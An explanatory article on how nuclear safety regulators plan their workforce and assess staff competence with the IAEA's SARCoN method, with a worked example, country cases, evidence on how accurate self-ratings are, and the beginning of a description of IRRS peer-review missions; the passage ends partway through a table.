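In Phase 2 the regulator needs a small but capable staff. Its managers have to choose a regulatory approach, define the licensing process and draw up a first workforce plan. The rule-writers have to issue safety requirements before the country invites bids, so that bidders know what their designs have to meet. The regulator also reviews the evaluation of the chosen site and decides whether to accept it.

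The hardest point for a new regulator is the start of Phase 3, when the future operator applies to build the plant. The regulator has to review the preliminary safety analysis, which covers many technical subjects, while its specialists are still inexperienced. The IAEA considers it likely that the regulator will still lack some of the competences it needs. The regulator can recruit experienced people from other organizations at home or abroad, hire outside experts, or train its own staff, and most new regulators will need a mixture of these.

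Training is the slowest option. According to the IAEA report, it takes several years to become a specialist who can work alone, and may take several more to become a senior one. If a company will apply to build a reactor in 2034 and a specialist takes four years to train, the regulator has to hire that person by 2030, possibly before the government has chosen a design. If it hires later, outsiders will have to do the review, but a recruit hired too early may have little to do and may accept a better offer from the plant's future operator, which needs the same kind of people.

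Many of those outsiders will probably come from the country that sells the reactor. A new nuclear state usually buys a proven design that the seller's regulator has already licensed, so the new regulator can use existing analysis. It can also send staff to work at the foreign regulator and invite experienced foreign staff to train its own. But it has to check the foreign rules against its own law, be able to evaluate the foreign regulator's work, and make the decision itself. The arrangement also poses some risk to the new regulator's independence, because the seller's government may want the sale to go through. The 2018 staffing guide lists national and commercial interests among the conflicts that a regulator should look for in outside experts.

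Once construction starts, the regulator's work shifts from reviewing documents to inspecting the site. Construction inspectors check that the builders follow the licence and the industrial codes for the design. When the plant is running, inspectors check that the operator keeps to its approved programmes and limits. Someone who is good at judging welds may know little about running a control room, so the regulator has to retrain its inspectors or hire different ones.

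New regulators can usually find graduates in most basic sciences at home, but often not in nuclear engineering. They can also recruit engineers from other industries. The country may have to strengthen its universities to supply enough candidates. The IAEA expects that by the start of commissioning the regulator will have all the competences it needs to oversee the running plant. The aim is for the regulator to need only limited outside support by then.

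The 2013 report lists the competences for each function in detail but gives no headcount for any phase. Managers can calculate the workload separately for each year, using figures for hours from a regulator that has licensed a similar plant. Finishing the imaginary 60,000-hour review in 18 months would take 27 people, nearly as many as the 34 posts needed to oversee two running reactors and 300 other users of radiation. A single calculation would either miss that peak, if it were based on the regulator's final size, or leave the country paying for reviewers it no longer needed.

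## SARCoN: mapping the competences a regulator needs and has

A regulator can learn from a workload calculation that it needs 34 people, but not what those people have to know. The IAEA offers a method for working that out, called SARCoN (Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs). Managers write down the level of competence each task requires, and staff and managers rate the competence the staff have. The regulator has a competence gap wherever the staff's level is below the required one.

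The method grew out of the IAEA's *Training the staff of the regulatory body for nuclear facilities* (TECDOC-1254, 2001), which sorted the competences of power and research reactor regulators into four groups. *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (Safety Reports Series No. 79, 2013) replaced that report, revised the four groups and extended them to regulators of all nuclear and radiation facilities. The detailed instructions for SARCoN are in TECDOC-1757 (2014) and TECDOC-1860 (2019). All four documents give non-binding advice.

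### The quadrant model

The IAEA calls the four groups quadrants. They contain 18 competence areas, each divided into KSAs, which are specific items of knowledge, skill or attitude that someone can rate. The areas and examples below come from the IAEA's 2013 report.

| Quadrant | Competence areas | Examples of KSAs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal, regulatory and organizational basis | 1.1 Legal basis<br>1.2 Regulatory policies and approaches<br>1.3 Regulations and regulatory guides<br>1.4 Management system | Understanding the powers of the regulator and its staff; being able to apply legal provisions; understanding industrial codes and standards |
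| 2. Technical disciplines | 2.1 Basic science and technology<br>2.2 Applied science and technology<br>2.3 Specialized science and technology | Understanding the fundamentals of a field such as metallurgy; being able to apply them to the safety of a facility; knowing a specialism deeply enough to resolve the regulator's technical problems |
| 3. Regulatory practices | 3.1 Review and assessment<br>3.2 Authorization<br>3.3 Inspection<br>3.4 Enforcement<br>3.5 Development of regulations and guides | Seeing when a review needs more information; recognizing a breach that needs immediate correction; judging whether a company's proposed remedy is adequate |
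| 4. Personal and behavioural competences | 4.1 Analytical thinking and problem solving<br>4.2 Personal effectiveness and self-management<br>4.3 Communication<br>4.4 Team work<br>4.5 Managerial and leadership competences<br>4.6 Safety culture | Explaining complex issues clearly; staying committed to a team's objectives when it does not support one's own ideas; having a questioning attitude |

Unlike the other quadrants, the technical quadrant is divided by depth of knowledge rather than by subject. An engineer's general grasp of heat and fluid flow belongs in area 2.1, an understanding of how power plants work in 2.2, and the ability to analyse a severe accident in 2.3. Area 2.3 alone lists 18 subjects, including fire protection, corrosion, software reliability and the transport of radioactive material.

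The report offers about 90 sample KSAs, but only five are technical, and those use phrases like "a particular field" without naming one. A regulator therefore has to write its own list of technical subjects. If it rates area 2.3 as a single item instead, an earthquake specialist and a corrosion specialist may both get a high rating, and nobody will notice that neither understands software.

Human and organizational factors can also be confused with quadrant 4, which is about how the regulator's own staff think and behave. They belong in quadrant 2, because the study of why people at a plant make mistakes is a technical subject.

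The boundaries between the quadrants are partly conventional. In the 2001 version, enforcement was in the legal quadrant, and auditing and investigation had their own headings. The number four is also somewhat arbitrary. The IAEA noted at the time that many models of human behaviour and adult learning also use four quadrants. For a regulator, how the competences are sorted matters less than whether the list includes all the important ones.

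### Why technical knowledge is not enough

Reviewing a safety case takes more than technical knowledge. The IAEA's 2001 report gives the example of a specialist who reviews one part of a plant's safety report. She needs to know the paths of all the reactor's cooling systems and how much heat the plant can remove in every mode of operation. She also needs to write well enough to report her findings and recommendations, and to hold the attitude that nothing may compromise safety. A reviewer who can't write clearly might find an error in a cooling-pipe calculation and still not get it corrected, because the colleagues who decide on the licence can't tell from her report how serious it is.

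Legal competence matters because a regulator can only act through the law. An inspector who is sure that a pump is unsafe has to know which requirement the company has breached and what she has the authority to order. If she gets this wrong, the company may have good grounds to challenge the order even though she was right about the pump. The IAEA's sample KSAs for quadrant 1 therefore include an appreciation of the rights of everyone affected by the regulator's legal powers.

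The 2013 report also contains an expert judgement of which areas each of a regulator's main functions requires. The next table counts them.

| Function | Quadrant 1 (4 areas) | Quadrant 2 (3 areas) | Quadrant 3 (5 areas) | Quadrant 4 (6 areas) | Total (18 areas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and assessment | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Authorization | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Inspection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
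| Enforcement | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Rule-making | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

Inspectors need the widest range of competences, which fits a job that people often do alone and in front of the company they are inspecting. All five functions draw on the legal and behavioural quadrants, but two have a zero for technical disciplines.

The IAEA lists only the competences it considers most critical, so a zero does not mean that staff need no skill in that area. It also says in a footnote that it expects enforcement staff to have a baseline of technical skills. Some entries for individual tasks are still hard to defend. The IAEA assigns all three technical areas to interviewing plant staff and examining records during an inspection, but none to judging afterwards whether the facility is safe. A regulator that copied these entries would require its inspectors to understand the evidence when they collect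 it but not when they draw conclusions from it. The IAEA does say that regulators may need to adjust the tables to their own organization and approach.

Competent staff do not guarantee a competent regulator. The IAEA's *SARCoN*, a web page about the method, describes staff competence as a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition. Even inspectors rated highly in every area cannot make up for a law that does not let them stop a reactor.

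### Basic, medium and high

The 2013 report defines three levels of competence:

- **Basic** is general competence in the area.
- **Medium** is enough for routine cases.
- **High** is what more sophisticated cases require, or work at the regulator's strategic level.

In the broken cooling pipe example, a person with basic competence might understand what the analysis is for and follow a summary of it. Someone with medium competence could check a standard analysis of a familiar design. Someone with high competence could judge an analysis that used a new computer code or covered a design that nobody in the country had licensed before.

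A regulator may use more than three levels or define them differently. The IAEA did not set a common scale in 2001 either, because it considered an international definition of levels "extremely difficult" to set. It gave the example of job advertisements that ask for "working" or "advanced" knowledge, where the employer and applicant each assume they know what the word means and may later find that they understood it differently. The same can happen between two managers at one regulator, so the regulator has to write down what each level means in practice before anyone starts rating. Even then, the ratings are comparable only within that regulator, because a "high" in one country may be a "medium" in another where the routine cases are harder.

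A single rating can also hide an uneven mixture of knowledge, skill and attitude. The Ibero-American Forum of Radiological and Nuclear Regulatory Agencies (FORO), a group of regulators from Latin America and Spain, dealt with this by rating the three separately. Its method is in the IAEA's *Guidelines on Devising a Programme for Competence Acquisition and Development among Nuclear Regulators* (2016). For some inspection competences, the FORO profile of a licensing coordinator calls for medium knowledge but high skill. A training manager learns more from separate ratings than from a combined one, but they require up to three times as many judgements.

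### Process 1: what each task requires

*Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)*, which Gil Martin (2016) wrote for an IAEA workshop in Morocco, describes SARCoN's three processes. The first process has three steps and produces competence profiles, which state the level of each competence that a task or post requires.

Managers begin by listing their unit's functions, which they take from the law, the regulator's structure and management system, and the IAEA's standards. The list covers the seven core functions, such as inspection and enforcement, and supporting ones such as legal assistance, research and international cooperation.

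The second step is to break each function down into tasks. "Inspection" is too broad to rate, because drawing up an inspection plan and questioning a shift supervisor require different abilities. Each task gets a number, a unit that leads it and, where necessary, a unit that helps. A regulator with a good management system should already have most of the tasks on file. The tasks can be quite specific. For example, FORO's profile of an inspector who oversees the construction of mechanical systems has 11 tasks, one of which is to check that the drawings match what the builders have built.

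The third step has three parts:

1. Managers set the level that each task requires, either for the 18 competence areas or for individual KSAs. They can also mark a competence as not applicable.
2. They assign the tasks to posts or to whole units.
3. They assign the posts to people or, again, to units.

The choice in the first part determines how much work the exercise takes. A regulator with 150 tasks has to make 2,700 judgements if it rates them against the 18 areas, and 13,500 if it uses 90 KSAs. Rating by area is quicker, but in area 2.3 one letter then has to cover 18 technical subjects. A sensible compromise might be to rate the legal and behavioural quadrants by area and the technical subjects one by one. The method allows this, and Gil Martin advises regulators to use common sense and decide for themselves how much detail they need.

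Managers rate the tasks before they assign them to people, which helps because it makes them think about the work itself. A manager who starts from the current staff will tend to describe the job as whatever those staff already do, and then find no gaps.

The assignments can become complicated. In one of Gil Martin's examples, tasks numbered as high as 212 are spread over 32 posts, many of which share tasks. FORO's model workforce for licensing and overseeing a power reactor is similar in size, with 28 posts. Some posts may need several people.

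The required levels depend on how the regulator divides its work. FORO's assessor of mechanical systems needs high competence in several parts of the assessment job, but only within mechanical engineering. A medium level is enough for one assessment competence, because the licensing coordinator has an overview of the whole assessment. In a small regulator without a coordinator, somebody else would need the high level. A regulator that copies another's profile without copying its organization can therefore end up with nobody who has a competence at the level it needs.

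### Process 2: what the staff have, and where it falls short

Staff rate themselves against the same list and levels. Managers help them, review the ratings and discuss any differences with them. People who do similar work can also rate themselves as a group, and Gil Martin mentions interviews as another source. The IAEA's 2013 report recommends drawing on annual performance reviews, because they already examine what each person can do. Self-ratings may be inaccurate, and managers' reviews can only partly solve that problem.

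A training coordinator then compares the two profiles. There is a gap if a person's level is below what the post requires, and a surplus if it is above. Surpluses are worth recording because they may fill gaps elsewhere. The coordinator can combine the results for a unit or for the whole regulator. Finally, managers decide which gaps matter most and plan how to close them.

### Process 3: doing it again

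Regulators change, and training sometimes fails, so the assessment has to be repeated. Gil Martin and Zimmermann, who presented an earlier draft of the method for the IAEA, both advise repeating it every three years in *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)*. The 2013 report sets no interval, but it says managers should examine reorganizations, new functions, new technology and changes at the licensees. If a power company announces a switch to digital controls a year after the last assessment, the regulator would be unwise to wait two more years for the next one.

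A repeat assessment is most useful if the regulator keeps the same tasks and definitions as far as it can. Otherwise it can't tell whether its staff have improved or "medium" has become easier to reach. If a task has changed, managers can rate the staff against both the old requirement and the new one.

### A worked example

The people and ratings in this example are imaginary. Ana, Ben, Carla and David review applications to change the licences of two reactors. In Process 1 their manager gives the unit three tasks and sets the required levels (B for basic, M for medium, H for high).

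| Task | Assigned to | Regulations and guides (1.3) | Accident analysis (2.3) | Software reliability (2.3) | Review and assessment (3.1) | Communication (4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review routine licence changes | All four posts | M | B | B | M | M |
| Review analyses of a broken cooling pipe | Carla's post | M | H | B | H | M |
| Review the replacement of analogue reactor controls with software | The unit | M | M | H | H | M |

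The company has not yet applied to replace its controls, so the manager has assigned that task to the whole unit, which the method permits. To keep the example simple, we assume that each post requires the highest level that any of its own tasks requires.

In Process 2, Carla first rates herself high in accident analysis. Her manager reminds her that she needed a colleague's help with an unfamiliar computer code last year, and they agree on medium. The next table compares each person's required level with their actual level. In the last column, the first letter is the highest level any of the unit's tasks requires, and the second is the highest level anyone in the unit has.

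| Competence | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and guides | M / H | M / M | M / M | M / M | M / H |
| Accident analysis | B / H | B / B | **H / M** | B / B | H / H |
| Software reliability | B / B | B / B | B / B | B / B | **H / B** |
| Review and assessment | M / H | M / M | H / H | M / M | H / H |
| Communication | M / M | **M / B** | M / M | M / M | M / M |

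Carla has a gap in accident analysis, but the unit as a whole does not, because Ana has the high level that the cooling-pipe reviews require and her own post needs only a basic one. If the manager gives those reviews to Ana and some of Ana's routine work to Carla, both will meet the requirements of their posts without taking a course.

In software reliability, by contrast, all four reviewers have exactly the basic level their posts require, so none of them has an individual gap. But the unit will have to review the new controls, which requires high competence, and none of the reviewers is near that level. The individual results don't show this gap because no individual is responsible for the task. The manager can find it only by comparing the unit's tasks with the combined competence of its staff.

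The unit column can also miss a gap. It shows none in communication, because three of the four reviewers write well enough. But Ben writes his own letters to the company, and his colleagues' skill doesn't make those letters clearer. One expert can cover the whole unit in accident analysis, because the others can pass that work to them, but not in a competence that everyone needs for their own work. Before deciding that the unit is covered, a manager has to know whether the work can be passed to a colleague.

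Converting the letters to numbers and adding up the individual gaps would miss the largest gap in the table, the missing software expertise. The scales that Gil Martin and Zimmermann present use only letters, but if, for illustration, basic counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, Carla and Ben each have a gap of 1. The individual gaps in the unit then add up to 2, and none of that total comes from the missing software expertise.

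Averages are worse, because they can hide one person's shortfall. The four posts require an average of 1.5 in accident analysis and the staff have an average of 1.75, which looks like a surplus even though Carla is not competent enough for her most important task. Averaging also treats the step from basic to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, when the second may take years longer. FORO's charts have a milder form of the same problem. They show a post's profile as a pie in which the radius of each slice is proportional to the level, so whoever draws one must first decide how much bigger "high" is than "medium".

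The table doesn't show hours either. Ana may be able to do the cooling-pipe reviews but have no time for them, and only a workload calculation would reveal this. She is also the only person in the unit with high competence in accident analysis. If a manager deletes her column, the unit's result for accident analysis falls from H / H to H / M, and the gap that the reorganization closed reopens. Repeating this for each person quickly shows which departures would leave the largest competence gaps.

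### Ranking the gaps

The IAEA advises senior managers to rank competence gaps by the risk they pose to the regulator's objectives and by their importance to safety, and to use the ranking in the regulator's plans. It offers no formula or weights, which is probably wise because the size of a gap is a poor measure of its importance. For example, a one-level gap in knowledge of emergency procedures could matter more than a two-level gap in project management.

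In the example, software reliability should come first, because a bad decision about a reactor's controls could affect safety directly and nobody in the unit can step in. How urgent it is depends on when the company will apply. If the application is five years away, the regulator has time to train someone, but if it is due next spring, the regulator will have to find outside expertise. Ben's writing comes second, because a colleague can check his letters for now. Carla's gap drops off the list once Ana takes over the cooling-pipe reviews.

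The ranking also has to account for future needs. The 2013 report calls for special attention to gaps that long-term plans suggest will widen, for instance because the country intends to build more facilities. A regulator with one specialist in radioactive waste may have no gap today but a serious one when the country's first reactor closes.

### Filling the gaps

The IAEA describes five ways to fill a gap, and leaves the mixture to each regulator.

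**Reorganization** is often the quickest option, since the regulator already employs the person it needs. It may move tasks between posts, as with Ana and Carla, or move people to new posts. But people may not want a job they are able to do. Ana might prefer varied work to working only on cooling pipes, and Carla might see the change as a demotion. The IAEA recommends open and honest discussion with everyone affected. Reorganization also can't close a gap like the one in software, where the regulator has no surplus to move.

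**Training** suits gaps that existing staff can close in the time available. The IAEA recommends a procedure called the systematic approach to training, which has five phases:

1. Analysis identifies the competences that people need and lack.
2. Design turns those needs into learning objectives, with a way of testing each one.
3. Development produces the teaching materials and the tests.
4. Implementation is the teaching itself.
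5. Evaluation examines whether the training worked and feeds the results into the next round.

SARCoN provides much of what regulators need for the first phase. The IAEA noted in 2001 that the approach takes considerable time and that regulators apply it less rigorously than power plants do.

The form of the training should fit the gap. A classroom course or private study may be enough for learning a new regulation, but skills usually require supervised practice. The IAEA's 2001 report describes on-the-job training in which a trainee first watches a task, then helps with it and finally does it. It makes the supervisor responsible for seeing that the trainee learns the whole job and does not just become "an extra pair of hands". For advanced methods of safety analysis, FORO considers on-the-job training the best option and sometimes the only one, but admits that it is hard to organize because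 the work may take place at a plant or in another country. Ben's problem is easier, and a short writing course followed by some months in which a colleague comments on his drafts might be enough.

**Recruitment** is mainly for closing long-term gaps. A competence profile is a better basis for a job advertisement than a list of degrees, and FORO suggests that the unit with the vacancy should also design a technical test for applicants. The quadrant model helps predict what a recruit will still lack. A software engineer from the aviation industry could fill most of the unit's gap in quadrant 2 on her first day, but the regulator would probably have to train her in quadrants 1 and 3.

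**Outside support** can come from consultants, technical support organizations, or experts provided by an international organization. The regulator still has to be an intelligent customer. The four reviewers have only a basic level in software reliability, and at least one of them would probably have to reach medium to supervise a contractor well. Outsourcing thus reduces the gap from two levels to one, which is much easier to close before the application arrives.

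**Knowledge networks** let regulators learn from one another. The Asian Nuclear Safety Network, for example, shares training materials and holds online seminars, and FORO supports training among its members. The IAEA also runs networks on regulation and safety assessment. If a foreign regulator has already reviewed the same digital controls, its staff can tell the unit which questions mattered and where the company's first answers fell short. Networks cost little, but they mostly pass on knowledge, and reviewers still have to learn to do the work themselves.

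In practice the unit would combine several of these. It could ask a foreign regulator for advice this year, send David on a placement to bring his software knowledge up to medium, and hire a contractor for the review. If it expects more digital systems, it could also start looking for a permanent specialist.

### The software and its two guides

The IAEA supplies a program with the method. It contains questions about the KSAs in every area of the quadrant model and processes the answers automatically, so the training coordinator doesn't have to compare thousands of ratings by hand. According to the IAEA's web page *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)*, a regulator can adapt the method and the program to its own circumstances and use them at any level of the organization. The agency offers seminars on how to do this.

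The program cannot decide what work the regulator has to do or how well its staff have to do it. If the manager in the example had left the new reactor controls off the task list, the program would not have revealed the gap in software reliability. Managers also have to decide the ranking and the plan. A regulator does not have to use every part of the method, and Gil Martin considers that for many countries just writing the competence profiles is a step forward.

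The IAEA's two guides to SARCoN, both titled *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)*, differ mainly in the regulators they serve. TECDOC-1757 (2014) is for regulators of nuclear installations, such as power reactors. It explains how to develop competence profiles and how to find and address gaps, and its appendix has more detailed examples of the three levels. TECDOC-1860 (2019) applies the method to regulators of radiation facilities and activities, such as hospitals and companies that use radioactive sources. It keeps the quadrant model and has a chapter on planning for future staffing needs and a questionnaire for developing competence profiles.

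Most of the practical difference is likely to be in quadrant 2. A regulator of hospitals needs people who understand medical physics and how to measure radiation doses, but it does not need anyone who understands reactor cores. Its legal and behavioural requirements will be much closer to those of a reactor regulator, since both have to inspect, enforce and explain their decisions.

Many regulators oversee both kinds of facility, and the IAEA says they can use the two guides together. A regulator that does so has to make sure the levels mean the same thing in both halves of the organization. If the hospital inspectors rate someone "high" after two years and the reactor inspectors only after ten, senior managers who rank the gaps across the whole regulator will spend training money on the wrong ones.

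## How SARCoN has been used and how far its results can be trusted

According to Gil Martin, many regulators around the world have used SARCoN successfully, in varying detail. Countries starting nuclear power programmes mainly use the competence profiles to plan their workforce and recruit. Countries with power plants use the competence gaps it identifies to choose between training, reorganization, recruitment and outsourcing. The IAEA also says the method is used extensively. Neither says how many regulators have used it or what counted as success, and detailed public results are hard to find. The fullest account comes from Latin America and Spain, and it deals mostly with what posts require rather than what staff can do.

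### The Ibero-American project

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, FORO, the group of Latin American and Spanish regulators, proposed a joint project on training the staff who oversee reactors. The project was called CReAN (Competences of Regulators in the Area of Nuclear Safety), and its results are in the IAEA's *Guidelines on Devising a Programme for Competence Acquisition and Development* (2016).

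The team first asked each participating country for a national report, following a common outline, on its reactors, the staff who regulated them, and how the regulator recruited and trained people. The team then drew up a list of strengths and weaknesses from seven countries' reports. Four FORO countries had regulated power reactors for more than 40 years, and most offered a good range of relevant degrees. But training at the regulators was largely informal and optional, and on-the-job training was informal in every country. Only three countries had a formal programme for new recruits. One had made training a full part of its quality management system and measured whether the training worked. Most of the regulators had an ageing workforce and had barely started preserving what older staff knew.

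The team then defined its model workforce of 28 posts, assuming that the regulator would do its own technical work without a support organization. On average, about 23 of the posts are needed while a reactor is being built, commissioned and operated. The team developed detailed competence profiles for three posts: the licensing coordinator, the site inspector and the mechanical systems specialist, who represented a larger group of technical specialists. It concluded that its model was "fit for practical application".

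The three profiles state what levels the posts require, and the main text of the guidelines reports no ratings of actual staff. The project therefore showed that experienced regulators from several countries could agree on what a site inspector needs to know, but not that they could tell which of their inspectors knew it. It also wasn't an independent trial, because FORO did the work while the IAEA was drafting SARCoN and helped to review the drafts.

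One practical result was a Spanish-language list of competences that any FORO member could adapt. The team also approached three European training providers, which were willing to help, and set out conditions for a regional network of work placements. For example, visitors' employers might pay for travel and accommodation, while the hosts covered the cost of the work itself. The guidelines leave the design of this network for the future.

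### Pakistan and South Africa

Pakistan's regulator, PNRA, has gone further and assessed its actual staff. It has compared the officers of its technical directorates with the IAEA's quadrant model three times since it was set up, according to its web page *Education & Training*. The page does not mention SARCoN, but the procedure is similar. PNRA uses the results, together with requests from its departments, to plan each year's courses at its training institute.

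Three rounds of assessment could show whether the training closed the gaps found in the previous round, but PNRA does not say on the page how many officers or tasks it assessed, what gaps it found, or whether they shrank.

South Africa's National Nuclear Regulator uses an adapted version of SARCoN. *Competency Management of the South African National Nuclear Regulator*, an undated conference abstract by Mmutle, a member of its staff, describes how the regulator identifies the knowledge, skills and attributes for each role. Managers use them in recruitment, training and succession planning. The abstract gives no figures for staff, tasks or gaps either. It shows that SARCoN can become part of a regulator's ordinary personnel work, but not whether the regulator makes better decisions as a result.

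Regulators can also manage competence well without SARCoN, at least in the judgment of foreign reviewers. The IAEA's *Staffing and competence of the regulatory body* lists six good practices from review missions between 2016 and 2018, and none of the entries mentions SARCoN. Reviewers praised Cyprus for having a committee of employees assess training needs every year, and Australia's radiation regulator for examining every post to see which departures would do the most harm.

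### What the steering committee has found

A committee of regulators, now called the Steering Committee on Regulatory Capacity Building, advises the IAEA on these matters. It grew out of a 2007 meeting on training and began work in 2009. At its tenth meeting, in December 2018, regulators from 27 countries reviewed the state of education and training. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says national strategies needed for regulatory competence*, they concluded that a few countries had a national strategy for supplying competent regulatory staff and many others had started on one, but more work was needed. The IAEA warned that regulators without a strategy might not find suitable candidates for future posts.

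"A few" and "many" are vague and describe the position eight years ago, and the report names no countries. The IAEA scheduled the committee's 18th meeting for 28 September to 2 October 2026 in Vienna. The agenda in its information sheet, *18th Meeting of the Steering Committee on Regulatory Capacity Building* (2026), included a hands-on demonstration of an improved version of the SARCoN software and an update on PROMIS, a system for monitoring countries' progress in building capacity. If countries report to PROMIS consistently, the committee could eventually give a number instead of "a few". The sheet was issued before the meeting, so it contains no conclusions.

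### How accurately people rate themselves

Better software will process the ratings faster, but the ratings still start with staff judging themselves. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

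Doctors are a closer comparison with nuclear inspectors than students are, since they too are highly trained and make decisions that affect safety. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian, Fordis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. In 13 of 20 comparisons, there was little or no relationship between the two, or an inverse one. Several of the studies found that self-ratings were least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

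A correlation of 0.29 is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose 100 staff need a certain competence and 50 of them fall short. The table shows what would happen if the regulator relied on self-ratings alone, assuming that both ability and ratings follow a bell curve. "Overrating" means that everyone rates themselves half a standard deviation too high, a moderate amount compared with the spread among staff.

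| Self-ratings | Real gaps found | Real gaps missed | False gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship to ability | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Correlation of 0.29 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.29, with overrating | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| Perfect correlation, with overrating | 31 | 19 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.29, the regulator finds five more of the 50 gaps than it would by chance. The correlation is only part of the problem. In the last row, the staff put themselves in exactly the right order, but the regulator still misses 19 gaps because a gap depends on whether a person reaches a fixed level, not on how she compares with her colleagues.

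These mistakes take a long time to correct. In the Ibero-American guidelines, the training stages before a specialist works at the high level take four and a half to eight years in total. A regulator that discovers a missed gap when the application arrives will have to buy in the expertise. False gaps cost less, but staff end up taking courses they don't need.

SARCoN may do better than the table suggests. The outside measures in these studies are imperfect, which lowers the correlation. Zell and Krizan also found that people rate themselves more accurately on specific abilities than on broad ones, which is another argument for rating technical subjects one by one. And much of a gap table concerns differences between subjects rather than between people, and an earthquake specialist surely knows that she is not also a software specialist.

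Self-ratings are probably least reliable for distinguishing medium from high competence. High competence means being able to handle unusual and difficult cases, and Zell and Krizan found that people's self-ratings were less accurate for complex and unfamiliar tasks. Someone who has reviewed 20 routine cooling-pipe analyses has had little chance to learn how well she would handle a new reactor design.

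### Reasons to rate high or low

Staff may also misrate themselves on purpose, because the ratings can affect their careers. The IAEA guidelines recommend linking promotion to the competences a person has acquired, and South Africa's regulator links competence management to pay and career progression. Both practices reward learning, but they also give employees who want promotion a reason to claim a high level. Staff may also fear that admitting a gap will count against them.

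An employee who wants a course abroad, or wants to avoid a difficult review, has an incentive to rate their own competence low. The head of a unit who wants another post can set the required levels high and rate the staff low, while one who has already told the director that everything is under control can set the levels low and rate the staff high. A regulator might also emphasize its gaps when it asks for money or foreign assistance and play them down before a peer review.

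The regulator can weaken some of these incentives by keeping the ratings used for planning separate from decisions about pay and promotion. It can also tell staff that their ratings will be checked. *Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability* (Mabe and West, 1982) analysed 55 studies and found that self-ratings were more accurate when people expected them to be compared with an outside measure. Anonymity also helped, but it is hard to combine with a method that has to identify who needs which training.

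### How much a manager's review helps

A manager's review can correct some of these errors, as it did when Carla, in the imaginary licensing unit, overrated herself in accident analysis. The review is most useful when the manager can point to a particular case, as Carla's manager did.

A manager's opinion is not an objective measure, though. Conway and Huffcutt (1997) compared ratings of job performance from different sources in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*. On average, employees' ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.22 with their supervisors' ratings. The correlation between supervisors' and colleagues' ratings was higher, but still only 0.34. If two people who work with an inspector often disagree about how good she is, at least one of them must often be wrong.

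A manager at a nuclear regulator may also know less about the subject than the employee under review. A former inspector who runs the licensing unit can tell whether an employee writes clearly and meets deadlines, but probably not whether he understands software reliability. For such subjects, a specialist from another unit or from a foreign regulator would be a better judge. Managers should also write down their own rating before they see the employee's. Otherwise they may approve the employee's rating because it looks plausible, and the regulator will not get an independent second opinion.

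### The case for using it anyway

SARCoN's defenders can fairly answer that it is a planning aid, not an examination. The IAEA tells regulators to tailor it to their own situation, and SARCoN's most valuable results may not need precise ratings. In the imaginary unit, the manager found that nobody could review the new reactor controls. That finding would be wrong only if all four reviewers had understated their knowledge of software by two levels. Writing down the tasks is also useful in itself, since a regulator that has never done so may not know that nobody is responsible for one of them.

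This defence works well for large gaps in a whole unit's knowledge, but less well for one-level differences between individuals, which make up much of a typical gap table.

The IAEA cautions that competent staff are necessary but not sufficient for a competent regulator. This does not address the criticism that the ratings may be wrong, which would leave managers not knowing whether their staff are competent.

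### What a proper test would involve

The IAEA's web page says that its steering committee has validated SARCoN, but doesn't explain how. A committee of experienced regulators is well placed to judge whether the list of competences is sensible and the steps are workable. But finding out whether a person rated "high" performs better than one rated "medium" takes measurements. The Pakistani and South African accounts don't describe any such measurements, and neither does the main text of the Ibero-American guidelines.

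A direct test would give reviewers a safety case containing errors inserted by other experts. Each reviewer would work alone, and graders who did not know the ratings would count the errors found and judge the written reports. A simulator or mock inspection could test inspectors in the same way. The regulator could then see whether staff with higher ratings did better work, and whether those rated "high" could handle the cases that its definition of that rating requires. A simpler check, which would cost very little, is to have two managers rate the same staff independently and see how often they agree.

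Few regulators have enough reviewers to run the full test alone. With 40 reviewers and an observed correlation of 0.29, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.55, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. With 200 reviewers, the interval would narrow to between 0.16 and 0.41. Most regulators don't have 200 people who review safety cases, so several countries would have to pool their staff, and they would first have to agree on what "medium" and "high" mean. FORO's members have already done some of this by agreeing on profiles for three posts.

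## How an IRRS peer review works

In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, experienced regulators from other countries make the judgement, whereas when staff rate themselves and managers check the ratings, everyone involved works for the regulator under examination. The IAEA created the IRRS in 2006 to replace several overlapping review services. The IAEA's *IRRS home* page gives a total of 149 missions from 2006 to 2024. The agency's statistics for 2018 to 2022 include follow-up visits, so the number of countries that have hosted a mission is probably much smaller. In November 2026, a team of 12 foreign experts and three IAEA staff completed a mission in Jordan, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026).

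Missions are peer reviews, "not inspections or audits", according to the IAEA's *Safety Experts Review U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2010). The United States hosted a mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2014, and has since spent several years deciding whether to host another.

### Invitation and scope

A mission begins when a government formally requests one, usually two or three years before the visit. The IAEA can suggest that a country ask for a mission but cannot send a team uninvited. It appoints a coordinator from its own staff. Six to nine months before the mission, the coordinator and the team leader meet the host's senior managers to agree on the terms of reference.

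The IAEA divides the review into 12 modules. A full-scope mission covers Modules 1 to 10 and some policy discussions, in which the reviewers and the host compare experience on questions the host finds difficult. Modules 11 and 12 are optional. A country may leave out some facilities or authorities if it justifies the omission, and the mission is then limited-scope.

| Module | Subject | What it covers on staffing |
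|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibilities of the government | Whether the government has given the regulator enough people and built up competence in the country |
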